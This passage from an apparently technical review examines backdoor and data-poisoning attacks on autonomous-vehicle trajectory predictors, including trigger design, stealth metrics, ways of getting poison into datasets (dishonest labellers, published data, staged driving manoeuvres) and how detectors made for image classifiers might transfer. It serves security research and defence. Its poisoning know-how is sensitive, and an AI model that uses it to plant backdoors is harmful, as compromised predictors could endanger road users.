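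However, a predictor without such a weakness could still learn the backdoor. In the poisoned data, a car braking behind the target vehicle does predict the recorded future. A model that learns from statistics alone cannot detect that this link is false, because the knowledge that drivers mostly respond to what is ahead of them comes from outside the data. Autobot cannot check the tracks either. *Latent Variable Sequential Set Transformers For Joint Multi-Agent Motion Prediction* (2021), which introduced it, lists as a limitation that the model relies on the perception system for its list of road users and does not account for errors in that list.

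### Could someone drive it?

Messaoud and colleagues contradict themselves on which trigger is easier to execute. When they present the results, they reject the behavioural trigger because it takes two coordinated cars, and choose the composite trigger because an attacker can perform it with one. In their summary of the attacks, they name the behavioural and composite triggers in that order and then call "the latter" hard to execute in practice, though they probably meant "the former". Their conference version drops that sentence and again gives ease of execution as the composite trigger's advantage.

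One car is easier to arrange than two, but the timing would still be difficult. Autobot receives a moving window of 2 seconds, and the full braking pattern fills that window only at the moment the car comes to rest. Half a second earlier, the window contains some steady driving and an unfinished stop. The distance between the cars also changes during braking. If both start at 10 m/s and the target vehicle keeps going, it covers 20 m while the attacker covers 10 m, so a gap of 25 m grows to 35 m. The team do not specify when the distance has to be right.

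A backdoor that tolerated such deviations would be easier to use, but ordinary traffic would activate it more often. In the conference version, Messaoud and colleagues say they added random noise to the triggers to allow for imprecise driving. They do not report how far a driver could deviate from the trigger before the attack failed, and they tested the attack only by editing recorded scenes.

### A second predictor and a second dataset

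Messaoud and colleagues released the 2023 study without peer review. Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models With Backdoors*, a peer-reviewed article in IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems. They added Argoverse 2, the successor to the Argoverse dataset, and Wayformer, another attention-based predictor. They kept the four types of trigger under slightly different names, reported that 5% poisoning was still enough to take over forecasts, and proposed a defence based on attention weights.

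Wayformer is a useful second test because it merges its different inputs early and applies attention to all of them together, whereas Autobot handles time and interaction in alternating steps. Wayformer was also one of the three predictors that Roelofs and colleagues found to depend on irrelevant road users. The attack worked on both Autobot and Wayformer, so the 2023 result is unlikely to have come from a peculiarity of Autobot or nuScenes. Both predictors rely on attention, though, so it remains unclear whether a braking car behind the target vehicle would work as well against a graph network such as LaneGCN.

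## How well hidden the poison is and what planting it requires

An attacker has to hide the altered scenes from anyone who inspects the training set and the backdoor from anyone who tests the finished model. Researchers use "stealthy" for either kind of hiding, and for other properties too. In the supplement to their CVPR paper, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call stealthiness subjective and dependent on the application. For images, researchers can use SSIM, a score of how similar two pictures look. For vehicle tracks, the team instead measured how well the attack survives defences, which is a different property from similarity.

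"Hidden" can mean at least five things in this field: the backdoored model has a normal error on clean data, the poisoned scenes have plausible recorded futures, the trigger vehicle moves naturally, ordinary traffic seldom produces the trigger, or the altered scenes agree with other records of the same road. An attack can be well hidden in one of these senses and poorly hidden in another.

### Normal error on clean data

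A developer can notice that poisoning has raised a model's error only by comparing the error with a baseline. For a public dataset, the developer can use published results for the same model. A company that trains on its own driving logs may have no clean baseline if the logs were poisoned from the start.

Because the victim's validation data may be poisoned too, Messaoud and colleagues also measured error on a partly poisoned validation set. On such a set, a backdoored model can appear more accurate than a clean one. Suppose 5% of the validation scenes contain their composite trigger and the braking response. A clean Autobot has an ADE of 3.5 m on clean scenes, and its predictions are about 8.4 m from the braking response, so its average error is 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 8.4 = 3.75 m. The backdoored model's predictions are only about 3.5 m from the response. If its error on clean scenes has risen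 by 0.2 m (an invented figure, since the team reports only that the rise is below 1 m), its average is 0.95 × 3.7 + 0.05 × 3.5 = 3.69 m, so a developer choosing between the two would pick the backdoored model.

tCA is the share of clean scenes in which the backdoored model is less than 0.5 m worse than a clean one. It can stay high while the average error rises. If every HiVT forecast got 0.49 m worse, tCA would be 100%, but the average displacement error (ADE) would rise 74%, from 0.66 m to 1.15 m.

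In the lane-bending attack, MMTransformer's clean error roughly doubled while its tCA stayed above 80%. A fixed threshold of half a metre is stricter for some models than for others, because it is three quarters of HiVT's clean ADE but only a seventh of Autobot's.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues misuse tCA themselves when they test whether smoothing the training paths removes the backdoor. Smoothing lowered tCA by 21.06 percentage points. They subtracted the 18.18% by which smoothing had raised the clean model's ADE, and concluded that the backdoored model was only 2.88% below its potential. But the subtraction is meaningless, because tCA is a share of scenes and the 18.18% is a relative change in an error measured in metres. After smoothing, the clean model had an ADE of 0.78 m on clean scenes and the backdoored model had 2.18 m.

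### Success without the attacker's path

tASR counts a triggered forecast as a success if its error is more than 1 m worse than a clean model's, so even a harmless forecast can count. Suppose a car drives straight on to (30, 0), with the self-driving car in the lane to its left, and the attacker wants the model to forecast a cut-in ending at (30, 3.5). With the trigger present, the clean model's final error is 1 m, while the backdoored model's forecast ends at (26, −0.5), 4 m from the true endpoint. The attack counts as a success because this error is 3 m worse than the clean model's. But the forecast ends 5.7 m from the attacker's chosen point and keeps the car in its own lane, slightly further from the self-driving car, so the planner has no new reason to brake.

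The 1 m threshold makes sense for a sideways error, but ADE and FDE also include errors along the lane, where 1 m often makes no difference to a planner.

Damage unrelated to the trigger also raises tASR, because the measure compares two models rather than two versions of a scene. If poisoning made a model 1.5 m worse everywhere, its tASR would be 100% even if the trigger had no effect. Its tCA would be 0%, which would reveal the problem, but milder cases are easier to miss. In the smoothing test, the trigger raised the backdoored model's ADE only from 2.18 m to 2.94 m, but tASR was 88.4%.

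A fairer figure would subtract the share of clean scenes that also get more than 1 m worse. The supplement doesn't report that share, but it can't exceed 25.8%, the share of clean scenes that fail the tCA test, so the corrected success rate would be at least 62.6%. The attack probably survives smoothing, but less well than the tASR suggests.

*IMPOSITION* has a similar gap. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues used directional measures to search for scenarios that cause a false lane change or a false speed change, but they scored the results by ADE and FDE, with the same thresholds as tCA and tASR. Their best attack on AgentFormer succeeds in 89% of scenes, but that rate doesn't show how many of those scenes contain a false lane change.

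Messaoud and colleagues report average distances to the implanted response instead of a success rate. A better test than either would be to count the triggered scenes in which the forecast is closer to the implanted response than to the true path, for both the poisoned model and a clean one.

### Errors outside the best candidate

Measures such as minADE_k can also fail to reveal a backdoor, because they score only the best of k candidate paths. Suppose a model forecasts three paths, each with a probability, for a car that actually drives straight on. If the trigger changes two of the paths and all of the probabilities, but the third path is still accurate, the minADE_k error stays low.

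| Candidate | ADE without trigger | Probability | ADE with trigger | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 m (straight on) | 70% | 0.5 m (straight on) | 10% |
| B | 2 m (slower) | 20% | 4 m (cuts in) | 45% |
| C | 3 m (turns right) | 10% | 4.5 m (cuts in) | 45% |

The minADE_3 is 0.5 m in both cases, so the attack counts as a failure under tASR if the clean model also scores 0.5 m. But the backdoored model now gives a 90% probability to the car cutting in, and a planner that uses these probabilities would probably brake. The change does appear in the probability-weighted average error, which rises from 1.05 m to about 3.9 m.

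In triggered scenes, this blind spot makes an attack look weaker than it is, and in clean scenes it can make the attack look better hidden, as Messaoud and colleagues suspected. A developer can reduce the risk by also scoring the most probable path.

### Plausible futures and natural manoeuvres

Someone who inspects the training scenes may notice an odd recorded future. The braking response in Messaoud and colleagues' attack is hard to spot because the car stays on its original path and starts slowing from its actual speed. Their right-hand curve is easier to spot because it often takes the car off the road. About 5% of futures in the clean dataset leave the road. Across the whole dataset, this share rises to 9% when the attacker poisons 10% of the data and to about 17% at 30%, which implies that around 45% of the altered curves leave the road.

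The lane-bending attack avoids this by moving the road to fit the false future. *IMPOSITION* may not need false futures at all, but its description is inconsistent. Its equation for the victim's training pairs the altered scenes with the normal future, while its explanation of gradient matching pairs them with the attacker's chosen future. If the equation is correct, a reviewer who checked only the recorded futures would find nothing wrong.

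A poisoned sample's past and future can contradict each other even when the future is real. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks world models, which generate the next frames of a driving video. The attacker inserts an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into four frames and leaves the next four unaltered, so the rider disappears between the fourth and fifth frames. Trajectory data can have the same mismatch, for example if a car's speed jumps where the recorded past meets an altered future.

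The trigger vehicle's movement also has to look natural. In the optimised version of *IMPOSITION*, the first-stage search may produce aggressive driving. The second stage adjusts the paths with the kinematic bicycle model, and the team call the result safe, although that model does not account for neighbouring cars. Messaoud and colleagues insert an extra car for some of their triggers and acknowledge that it may collide with others unless the attacker prevents this.

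### Common triggers and rare ones

A common manoeuvre used as the trigger looks innocent, but it activates the backdoor by accident, and the model learns the backdoor poorly. A rare manoeuvre avoids both problems but is easier to find by statistical analysis of the dataset.

The results of *IMPOSITION* fit Messaoud and colleagues' finding that rare triggers work best. For AgentFormer, measured by ADE, the optimised scenarios succeed in 89% of cases with 91% clean accuracy, and the handcrafted ones succeed in 61% with 79% clean accuracy. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues say that optimisation makes the scenarios rarer, but they don't measure how often either kind occurs. The optimisation also selects paths that mislead a surrogate model, so rarity may explain only part of the difference.

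Poisoning makes a rare pattern common in the dataset. Suppose 0.1% of the 32,186 nuScenes training instances, or 32, contain a manoeuvre. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attacker adds about 1,600 more, so the manoeuvre becomes some 50 times as common. Identical copies stand out even more. Messaoud and colleagues found their slow-fast-slow pattern by clustering the data, and a developer could use the same method to look for an oversized cluster. Their braking trigger is harder to find this way because its length varies with the car's speed.

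A combination of ordinary movements is a better compromise because a developer has to look for the right combination. With 10 types of manoeuvre and 8 positions around the target vehicle, there are 80 possible descriptions of one neighbouring car and 3,160 pairs of different descriptions. The poisoned pair would appear far too often, but only a developer who used suitable categories would notice this.

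*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* is the only one of these studies to estimate how often its triggers occur in real traffic. The estimate uses NGSIM, a set of vehicle tracks from American motorways and city streets in 2005 and 2006. One trigger, two cars passing on both sides at once, made up 0.130% of passing events. The figures for the other two triggers were 0.100% and 0.065%.

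These figures are rough because the team used passing events as the denominator for all three triggers, though that denominator suits only the first, and searched for simpler events than the actual triggers. For example, one trigger is a car braking while another overtakes, but the team counted any car that stayed about 50 feet ahead for 3 seconds.

Even if 0.13% is correct, the trigger may occur too often for an attacker. A car that other drivers pass 100 times a day would meet the trigger about once every eight days. In a fleet of 1,000 such cars, the backdoor would activate 130 times a day.

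Scenes that almost match the trigger, such as a single car passing, can also activate the backdoor by accident. In simulation, they made the backdoored driving policies fail in 78% to 100% of runs. Adding such scenes to the training data reduced the failure rate to between 0% and 13%. Some of the remaining failures were probably ordinary mistakes, because a clean policy also failed in about 20% of runs on the harder maps.

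To get this precision, the team added as many near-miss scenes as poisoned ones, which doubles the number of scenes the attacker has to supply. When they used near misses closer to the trigger, the attack's success rate with two passing cars fell from 100% to 91%.

They also failed to teach the policy to respond only to a particular speed. They intended the trigger to be two cars passing at 60 mph, but it worked at any speed from 25 to 80 mph, and near-miss scenes at other speeds did not fix this. If a predictor generalised in the same way, counting exact matches of the trigger in traffic data would underestimate how often the backdoor activates by accident.

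### Other records of the same road

Nobody has tested any of the attacks on predictors by comparing the poisoned data with other records of the same place, so what follows is reasoning, not a published result. In both nuScenes and Argoverse, scenes recorded in the same area share a map. The lane-bending attack moves lanes by up to 11.5 m, which creates a problem for the attacker however they store the change.

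An attacker who bends a street in the shared map also bends it in every clean scene recorded there, so cars in those scenes appear to drive beside the lane. If the attacker bends it only in a file prepared for one training instance, that file no longer matches the map or any other instance on the same street. The 32,186 training instances in nuScenes come from at most 1,000 recordings, so each recording has at least 32 on average. A developer could place the lanes from each instance on the shared map and flag any that are more than, say, half a metre out.

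The comparison requires each scene's location. Models usually receive coordinates measured from the target vehicle, and an attacker who distributes data in that form could leave out the city coordinates. A developer who starts from the original map and prepares the data independently would not load the bent lanes.

The braking attack doesn't change the map, but it may make the training instances inconsistent with each other. Each nuScenes instance covers 8 seconds of a 20-second recording, so instances for the same car can overlap, and one instance's future may be another's history. If the attacker edits them separately, the car may brake in one instance and keep driving at the same moment in another. Editing the car's whole track once avoids this contradiction but also changes otherwise clean instances that include the car.

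The camera images and laser measurements are harder to fake than the tracks. They would show that a supposedly braking car drove on, or that an inserted car was never there. *IMPOSITION* also adds vehicles to its scenes, so it has the same weakness. A developer who receives only the tracks cannot check them against the images and measurements.

### How much data an attacker has to alter

At a 5% poisoning rate, an attacker has to alter 1,600 nuScenes instances, as many as there are in about 50 recordings, or 17 minutes of driving. The same rate in Argoverse requires altering 10,300 sequences, which add up to more than 14 hours. A script can edit that many files quickly, so the attacker's main problem is the risk that someone inspects one of them.

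A company's own training data may be much larger. If it had 10,000 hours of driving, 5% would be 500 hours. Nobody has shown whether an attack on a predictor needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of scenes. If a fixed number is enough, a larger dataset would be no harder to poison.

Researchers tried no poisoning rate below 5% in the 2023 experiments on predictors, so the minimum effective rate may be lower. In the study of driving policies, the standard rate was 10%, and near-miss scenes made up another 10%.

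### Ways into a dataset

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, write that an attacker can interfere with a vehicle's vision system through the data, the model or the live input. Most attacks on predictors depend on access to the data, but the papers describing them rarely explain how the attacker gets that access.

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* suggests that an outside labelling company could plant the poison. It notes that nuScenes and PandaSet, another driving dataset, credit Scale AI for their labels, and that BDD100K, a set of driving videos, used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. These examples show that outsiders handle such data, but they aren't evidence that any outsider has altered it.

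Planting the poison through labellers doesn't fit that study's own attack very well, because the attacker has to change the self-driving car's recorded steering and throttle, as well as the rewards used in training. Labellers normally mark other road users and have no reason to handle either.

In nuScenes, the labelled boxes determine each car's path, so a dishonest labeller could move them to create both the trigger and the false future path. But the nuScenes team checked the position of every box, and a labeller who works only on boxes could not bend the lanes on the map. Argoverse gets its paths from automatic tracking, so an attacker would need access to the tracking software or the finished files.

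An attacker could also publish poisoned data or add it to a public collection. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer uses such data to generate more training data. They deleted half the points from some 3D models of objects, trained a generator on the damaged set, and then trained a classifier on the generator's output. With 40% of the target class poisoned, the attack made the classifier miss additional objects equal to 17.6% of the test set, compared with 5.8% when the classifier was trained directly on the damaged 3D models.

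Developers who generate synthetic traffic from public recordings could face the same problem. But the experiment didn't involve trajectories or a trigger, and the poison only made the classifier less accurate. It is unknown whether a generator would preserve the link between a manoeuvre and a false future trajectory.

### Poisoning by driving

An attacker without access to any files could drive the trigger maneuver near the cars that collect the data. Those cars would record it as a real event, so it would agree with the map, the camera images and the publisher's checksums. But driving the trigger does not change what the target vehicle does next. If the attacker brakes behind a stranger who drives on, the recording pairs the trigger with normal driving, which makes it a clean example that weakens the backdoor.

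The trigger becomes linked to the implanted response only if the target vehicle actually carries out that response. Two accomplices could do this, one braking behind while the other brakes in front. Messaoud and colleagues mention that an attacker could record their own driving for both the trigger and the response, but did not try it.

A single driver could plant the poison if the trigger vehicle were also the target vehicle. For example, the driver could repeatedly drift slightly to the right and then cut in to the left near data-collecting cars. Later, the drift alone might make a self-driving car expect a cut-in and brake. Every recorded trajectory would be real, so no check for false data could find the poison. However, the driver would have to be able to safely perform, in traffic, whatever maneuver the attack teaches the model to expect.

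The amount of driving required is a serious obstacle. If an attacker staged one manoeuvre every five minutes and each produced one usable training instance, 1,600 instances would take more than 130 hours of driving beside the data-collecting cars, whose crews might notice the same vehicle reappearing. But a dataset such as Argoverse deliberately selects turns and lane changes, so it would keep more of the staged lane changes than a random sample of traffic would.

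Messaoud and colleagues write that industry considers attacks through training data the most relevant kind, citing *Adversarial Machine Learning-Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), which concerns machine learning in general. They recommend checking all existing trajectory datasets for triggers paired with implanted responses. Neither they nor Lazrag and colleagues cite a real case of someone poisoning a driving dataset, and the driving-policy study presents the dishonest labeller as an assumption.

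## Why detectors built for image classifiers do not transfer directly

Most established methods for detecting backdoors were made for image classifiers, which have a short list of possible answers and whose triggers are often the same patch in every image. A trajectory predictor outputs coordinates, and its trigger is a movement that varies from scene to scene. Researchers have barely tried the classifier methods on trajectory predictors. The closest evidence comes from models that estimate where a person is looking or forecast sensor readings.

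### Five methods from 2018 and 2019

| Method | Year | What the defender does | Expected sign of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 2019 | Searches for the smallest patch that forces each class | One class needs a far smaller patch than the others |
| Activation clustering | 2018 | Compares the network's internal vectors for all training examples of a class | The class splits into two groups |
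| Spectral signatures | 2018 | Finds the direction in which those vectors vary most | Poisoned examples lie far out along it |
| STRIP | 2019 | Blends a suspicious input with clean ones | The predicted class hardly changes |
| Fine-pruning | 2018 | Removes neurons that are idle on clean data, then retrains briefly | None: it tries to remove the backdoor without looking for it |

Activation clustering and spectral signatures need the training data, so someone who receives only a finished model cannot use them. Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning work on the finished model, and STRIP checks each input while the model is in use.

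Researchers still use these methods as baselines, but none is a reliable defence on its own, even for images. Newer attacks violate their assumptions. WaNet, for example, warps the whole image slightly, so there is no patch to find. Messaoud and colleagues describe the field as an arms race in which stronger attacks keep defeating published defences.

### Searching without a list of classes

For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for a mask m and a pattern p that turn an image x into

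x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p,

where m has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The search favours small masks that make the classifier output the chosen class for every image. In the *BadNets* sign detector, a square the size of a Post-it note should be enough to force "speed limit", while other classes would need much larger changes. The defender flags any class whose mask is unusually small.

Predicted paths do not come from a fixed list of classes that a defender can scan. Dividing an area of 60 by 20 metres into one-metre squares would give 1,200 possible end points to scan, and many different paths lead to each one.

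Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, found a way to avoid scanning possible target outputs. They studied regression models, which output continuous values, and mainly tested gaze estimation, in which a model predicts gaze direction from a photograph of a face. They assume the attacker wants the same false direction for every face that carries the trigger. The defender can therefore look for a small change to the images that makes all the outputs nearly identical, without knowing that direction.

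The method, DRMGuard, trains a network to make this change while keeping three quantities low: the variance of the outputs, the size of the change, and the variation in the angles between the model's internal vector for an image and the weights that convert this vector into the output. Across four attacks and two datasets, these angles varied less than a tenth as much with the trigger as without it. If the network succeeds with a change smaller than a fixed threshold, DRMGuard flags the model.

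At first, DRMGuard's search erased the eyes, which made every face look alike to the model and produced similar outputs even from clean models. Du and colleagues had to limit how much the search could change the regions that affect the output most. Without that limit, DRMGuard flagged every clean model.

The table compares DRMGuard with a version of Neural Cleanse that searches for the false direction along with the patch. It gives each method's AUC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

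| Attack | Adapted Neural Cleanse | DRMGuard |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 0.270 | 1.000 |
| Input-aware (a new trigger for each image) | 0.300 | 1.000 |
| WaNet (warped image) | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Clean label | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| All four | 0.379 | 1.000 |

An AUC of 0.005 means the adapted Neural Cleanse ranked almost every clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored ones. Reversing the ranking would detect the clean-label attack but miss WaNet.

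DRMGuard's perfect AUC overstates how well it works in practice, because a user also has to choose the threshold. With the fixed threshold, it wrongly flagged one of ten clean models on the same dataset. On another gaze dataset, ColumbiaGaze, it missed two of ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged four of ten clean ones.

*SecureGaze* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of a closely related method, which detected 199 of 200 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5 of 40 clean ones. The adapted Neural Cleanse again did worse than guessing, with AUCs of 0.385 and 0.419 on the two datasets.

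### When the false output depends on the scene

Both gaze defences rely on the attacker wanting the same output every time. In traffic, the implanted response depends on the target vehicle's speed and route. In an invented example, three cars are driving straight ahead, and a clean model forecasts that each will keep its speed for 6 seconds. One attacker trains the model to predict that each car will stop within 2 seconds, and another trains it to predict that each will end up 8 m to the right.

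| Speed | Clean forecast | Braking response | Right-hand curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | (24, 0) | (4, 0) | (24, −8) |
| 8 m/s | (48, 0) | (8, 0) | (48, −8) |
| 12 m/s | (72, 0) | (12, 0) | (72, −8) |

The variance of the distance along the road is 384 m² for both the clean forecasts and the curve, but about 11 m² for the braking response. A search for similar outputs might find the braking backdoor but would probably miss the curve.

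A defender could instead look for a trigger that changes every forecast in the same relative way. In the example, the curve moves each end point 8 m to the right, and braking shortens each path by five sixths. Nobody has tested this on a trajectory predictor.

A defender also has to replace the image patch, and could search instead over the manoeuvres of a nearby vehicle, using the kinematic bicycle model and limits on acceleration and steering to keep them drivable. For a nuScenes history of four positions, about ten numbers describe such a manoeuvre: the starting position, heading and speed, plus an acceleration and a steering angle for each of three steps. This search has far fewer variables than one over the pixels of a photograph. Messaoud and colleagues also think defenders have an advantage here, because trajectory data are simpler and more structured than images.

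As in the erased-eyes example, this search, which is also untested, would flag clean models for sensible reactions, such as forecasting braking when a car stops directly ahead of the target vehicle. Restricting the search to vehicles behind the target would avoid many of these false alarms and could still find Messaoud and colleagues' composite trigger. But it would miss the lane-bending attack, in which the target vehicle performs the trigger itself. The search would also have to cover several vehicles at once to find the scenarios in *IMPOSITION*, which Pourkeshavarz and colleagues build from individually normal movements.

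Some predictors adjust a set of typical paths or choose among candidate end points, so they score a limited number of options before they output coordinates. A defender could scan these options much as Neural Cleanse scans classes, though this is untested.

### Groups without class labels

Activation clustering collects the internal vectors of all training examples with the same label, splits them into two groups, and flags an unusually small group as suspicious. In the *BadNets* example, the images labelled "speed limit" should separate into real speed-limit signs and stop signs with yellow squares.

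Spectral signatures also starts with the examples in one class. It subtracts the average vector from each example's vector, finds the direction in which the results vary most, and scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. If genuine examples lie within 1 unit of the average along that direction and poisoned ones lie 8 units away, the genuine examples score at most 1 and the poisoned ones score 64. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

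Traffic scenes have no class labels, and treating them all as one class would not help much, because the largest differences would probably be between fast and slow cars or between straight roads and junctions. Those differences would hide a poisoned 5% of the scenes.

A defender could group scenes by manoeuvre, using either the recorded future or the model's forecast. Suppose 10% of clean futures in the nuScenes training set show hard braking, and an attacker poisons 5% of the set with a braking response. The braking group then contains about 3,060 clean scenes and 1,610 poisoned ones, so about a third of the group is poisoned, compared with 5% of the whole set.

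If only 2% of clean futures show hard braking, poisoned scenes make up 72% of the hard-braking group. A method that treats the smaller cluster as poisoned would then remove the clean scenes. This could easily happen with Messaoud and colleagues' attack, since they say their braking response does not occur in the clean data. A defender should also check whether the whole group is larger than expected.

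Grouping scenes by manoeuvre is an untested way to apply either method to a predictor. Even with suitable groups, the poisoned scenes might not separate from the clean ones. Both methods failed against the driving controller in *Don't Watch Me*, and clean and poisoned scenes overlapped in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' plot of AgentFormer's internal vectors. The gaze results are more encouraging because the trigger drew the internal vectors towards similar angles, but those models had learned a single false output. A braking response that varies with speed may leave the vectors more spread out.

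### Blending two scenes

STRIP blends a suspicious image with many clean ones and records the classifier's output for each blend. Blending a clean stop sign with another image should spread the probability over several classes, while a strong trigger keeps most of it on one class. STRIP measures this spread with entropy, which is low when the probability is concentrated on one class. With ten classes, probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% on four of them give 1.85 bits. If the trigger keeps one class at 99% and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.11 bits.

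Blending two traffic scenes in this way makes no sense. Averaging a left turn and a right turn gives a path straight ahead, possibly through a traffic island. The scenes may also contain different numbers of vehicles and different roads.

Detectors that rely on entropy also transfer poorly. Many predictors give a probability for each candidate path, but candidate 1 may be a left turn in one scene and a stop in the next. Several candidates can also be nearly the same path. If a trigger bends all five paths to the right and each has a probability of 20%, the entropy is 2.32 bits, the maximum for five candidates, even though all five paths go the same way.

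A defender could keep the target vehicle and one suspicious vehicle in place, replace the other traffic with vehicles from similar scenes, and measure the distances between the forecasts. If the forecasts stay close together but change sharply when the defender removes the suspicious vehicle, that vehicle may be a trigger. No one has tried this on a backdoored predictor, and ordinary traffic would complicate it because a car braking in front should have the same effect on the forecast. Clean predictors also react to vehicles that a driver would ignore.

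The extra forecasts needed for this check also take time, which matters because a self-driving car has to repeat its forecasts continually. Du and colleagues (2024) rejected methods that inspect every input because of the time they take. A developer could still run the check on recorded drives.

### Backdoors in forecasts of sensor readings

Time-series forecasting is closer to trajectory prediction than gaze estimation is, because its inputs and outputs are both sequences. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its attack as the first backdoor on models that forecast many related series together. Three of its five datasets contain traffic flow data, and the models forecast the next 12 readings in each series from the previous 12.

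The attacker picks 3% of the time steps and 30% of the series. At each chosen step, the attacker overwrites the last four readings with a trigger and the next seven with a false pattern. A graph network generates the trigger from earlier readings, and Lin and colleagues trained it in alternation with a surrogate forecaster. They chose time steps where a clean model forecasts worst, because the attack worked better there in their tests.

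On the traffic dataset PEMS03, the average distance between the forecasts and the attacker's false pattern fell from 35.6 in clean models to 17.5 in backdoored ones, while the error on clean data rose only from 17.3 to 18.2. A triggered forecast was therefore about as close to the attacker's pattern as an ordinary forecast was to the truth. Messaoud and colleagues found roughly the same for braking. Randomly generated triggers reduced the distance to 22.0, so optimising the trigger contributed only part of the effect.

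Lin and colleagues also tried to find the poisoned readings with two anomaly detectors, which had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.65. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with different settings and measured AUCs of 0.60 to 0.80 on three power-load datasets. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean data, neither detector caught more than 13% of the poisoned data on average.

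*BadTime* is a new attack that extends the forecasts from 12 steps to as many as 720. It can spread the trigger over series other than the one whose forecast it changes, much as a car behind the target vehicle can change the target's forecast. But its attacker controls the training procedure, unlike attackers in most work on trajectory predictors.

These attacks resemble traffic scenes in other ways. *BACKTIME* adds its false pattern to the last normal reading, so the implanted response depends on that reading, as a braking response depends on speed. The attacker must also produce the trigger before knowing the readings that follow. These forecasting models train on overlapping time windows, some of which contain only part of the trigger. A window over a car's history can also contain only part of the trigger as it moves forward step by step.

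A detector that works on sensor readings would still need to be tested on traffic data, because the two kinds of data differ. Each sensor series comes from a fixed source, while vehicles enter and leave a traffic scene and their order in the list has no meaning. An attacker can write values directly into sensor data without having to produce them by driving a vehicle. Sensor data also have no lane map that could expose an impossible value.

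### Removing idle neurons

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean data through the model, removes the least active neurons and briefly retrains the rest.

Du and colleagues argue that this assumption suits classifiers because a classifier outputs the class with the highest score. A few neurons that add a large amount to one score can decide the result, whatever the others contribute. In a regression model, every neuron in the last layer contributes to the output. If the normal outputs for two images are 30 and 50, and the attacker wants 10 both times, the trigger has to subtract 20 from one and 40 from the other, which a fixed contribution from a few idle neurons can't do.

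This argument may apply less well to trajectories. An attacker who wants every path to end 8 m further to the right needs the same sideways shift each time, and a few neurons could produce it. Pruning might therefore work better against a curve response than against a fixed gaze direction, but this conjecture has not been tested experimentally.

The table compares the gaze results for pruning and retraining. It gives average errors in degrees for images with the WaNet trigger, so a successful repair has a high value in the middle column and a low value in the right column.

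| Repair | Distance from the attacker's direction | Distance from the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 15.90 |
| Fine-pruning | 6.68 | 16.82 |
| Retraining on clean images | 13.96 | 4.32 |
| DRMGuard | 15.36 | 3.29 |

After fine-pruning, the model's output is no longer close to the attacker's target, but it is even further from the truth. The comparison may be unfair, because *SecureGaze* describes this baseline as only removing neurons, without the retraining that is part of fine-pruning. DRMGuard retrains the model on clean images and on copies with the reconstructed trigger added, all with correct labels. Retraining on clean images alone achieves most of the same improvement.

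Xiang and colleagues tested pruning and retraining separately on *BadTime*. They measured the percentage of the backdoor that each method removed. At 100%, triggered forecasts are as far from the attacker's pattern as a clean model's forecasts are. The ranges cover three datasets.

| Repair | With 5% of the training data | With 50% of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 13–34% | 12–34% |
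| Retraining | 18–52% | 86–95% |
| Fine-pruning | 21–68% | 62–98% |

Pruning barely weakened the backdoor, even though it deleted 90% of the channels (groups of neurons) in the targeted layer. Retraining accounted for most of the reduction in the backdoor's effect, but only with a lot of data. The error on clean data hardly changed after any of the repairs, so a developer could not use it to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

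These repairs also require data that the defender knows to be clean. In *BadTime*, the victim has such data because the attacker adds the poison later, during training. But if a developer downloads a poisoned trajectory dataset, retraining on half of it would teach the model the backdoor again. The developer would need new recordings or an independently checked part of the dataset.

*TimeGuard* (2026) proposes a defence for time-series forecasting that works during training and aims to produce a clean model from poisoned data. It also describes a competition in which entrants reconstruct triggers from backdoored models used in space operations. The entrants receive clean data and clean models of the same design, and the triggers are fixed patterns. A developer with a trajectory predictor they suspect is backdoored may have neither clean data nor clean models, and the trigger they are looking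 for would be a manoeuvre that changes with the traffic.

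## Defences tested on driving data, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have tested seven defences against the attacks on trajectory predictors themselves. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested three against their lane-bending attack. Messaoud and colleagues tested three against their braking attack in 2023 and a fourth in 2025. Each team tested defences only against its own attack, so a defence that helps against one may not help against the other.

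### Clipping gradients and adding noise

In ordinary training, a scene with a long gradient moves the network's weights further than one with a short gradient. Gradient clipping sets a maximum length. If the limit is 5 and a scene's gradient is (30, 40), which has a length of 50, the training software shrinks it to (3, 4). It then adds random noise, which should keep the network from learning patterns that only a few scenes contain.

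Pourkeshavarz and colleagues chose this defence because earlier work had found it effective against attacks that use gradient matching. They took the clipping and noise values from that work and reported results for the values that weakened their attack most.

| Victim | tCA, no defence | tCA, with defence | tASR, no defence | tASR, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 95.3% | 93.3% | 91.1% | 88.5% |
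| MMTransformer | 84.2% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 74.0% |

The team describe these changes as improvements of up to 3% in tCA and 6% in success rate. These must be relative changes, since the largest drop in success rate is 4.6 percentage points. The change in tCA is not an improvement for the developer, because it means more clean forecasts got worse.

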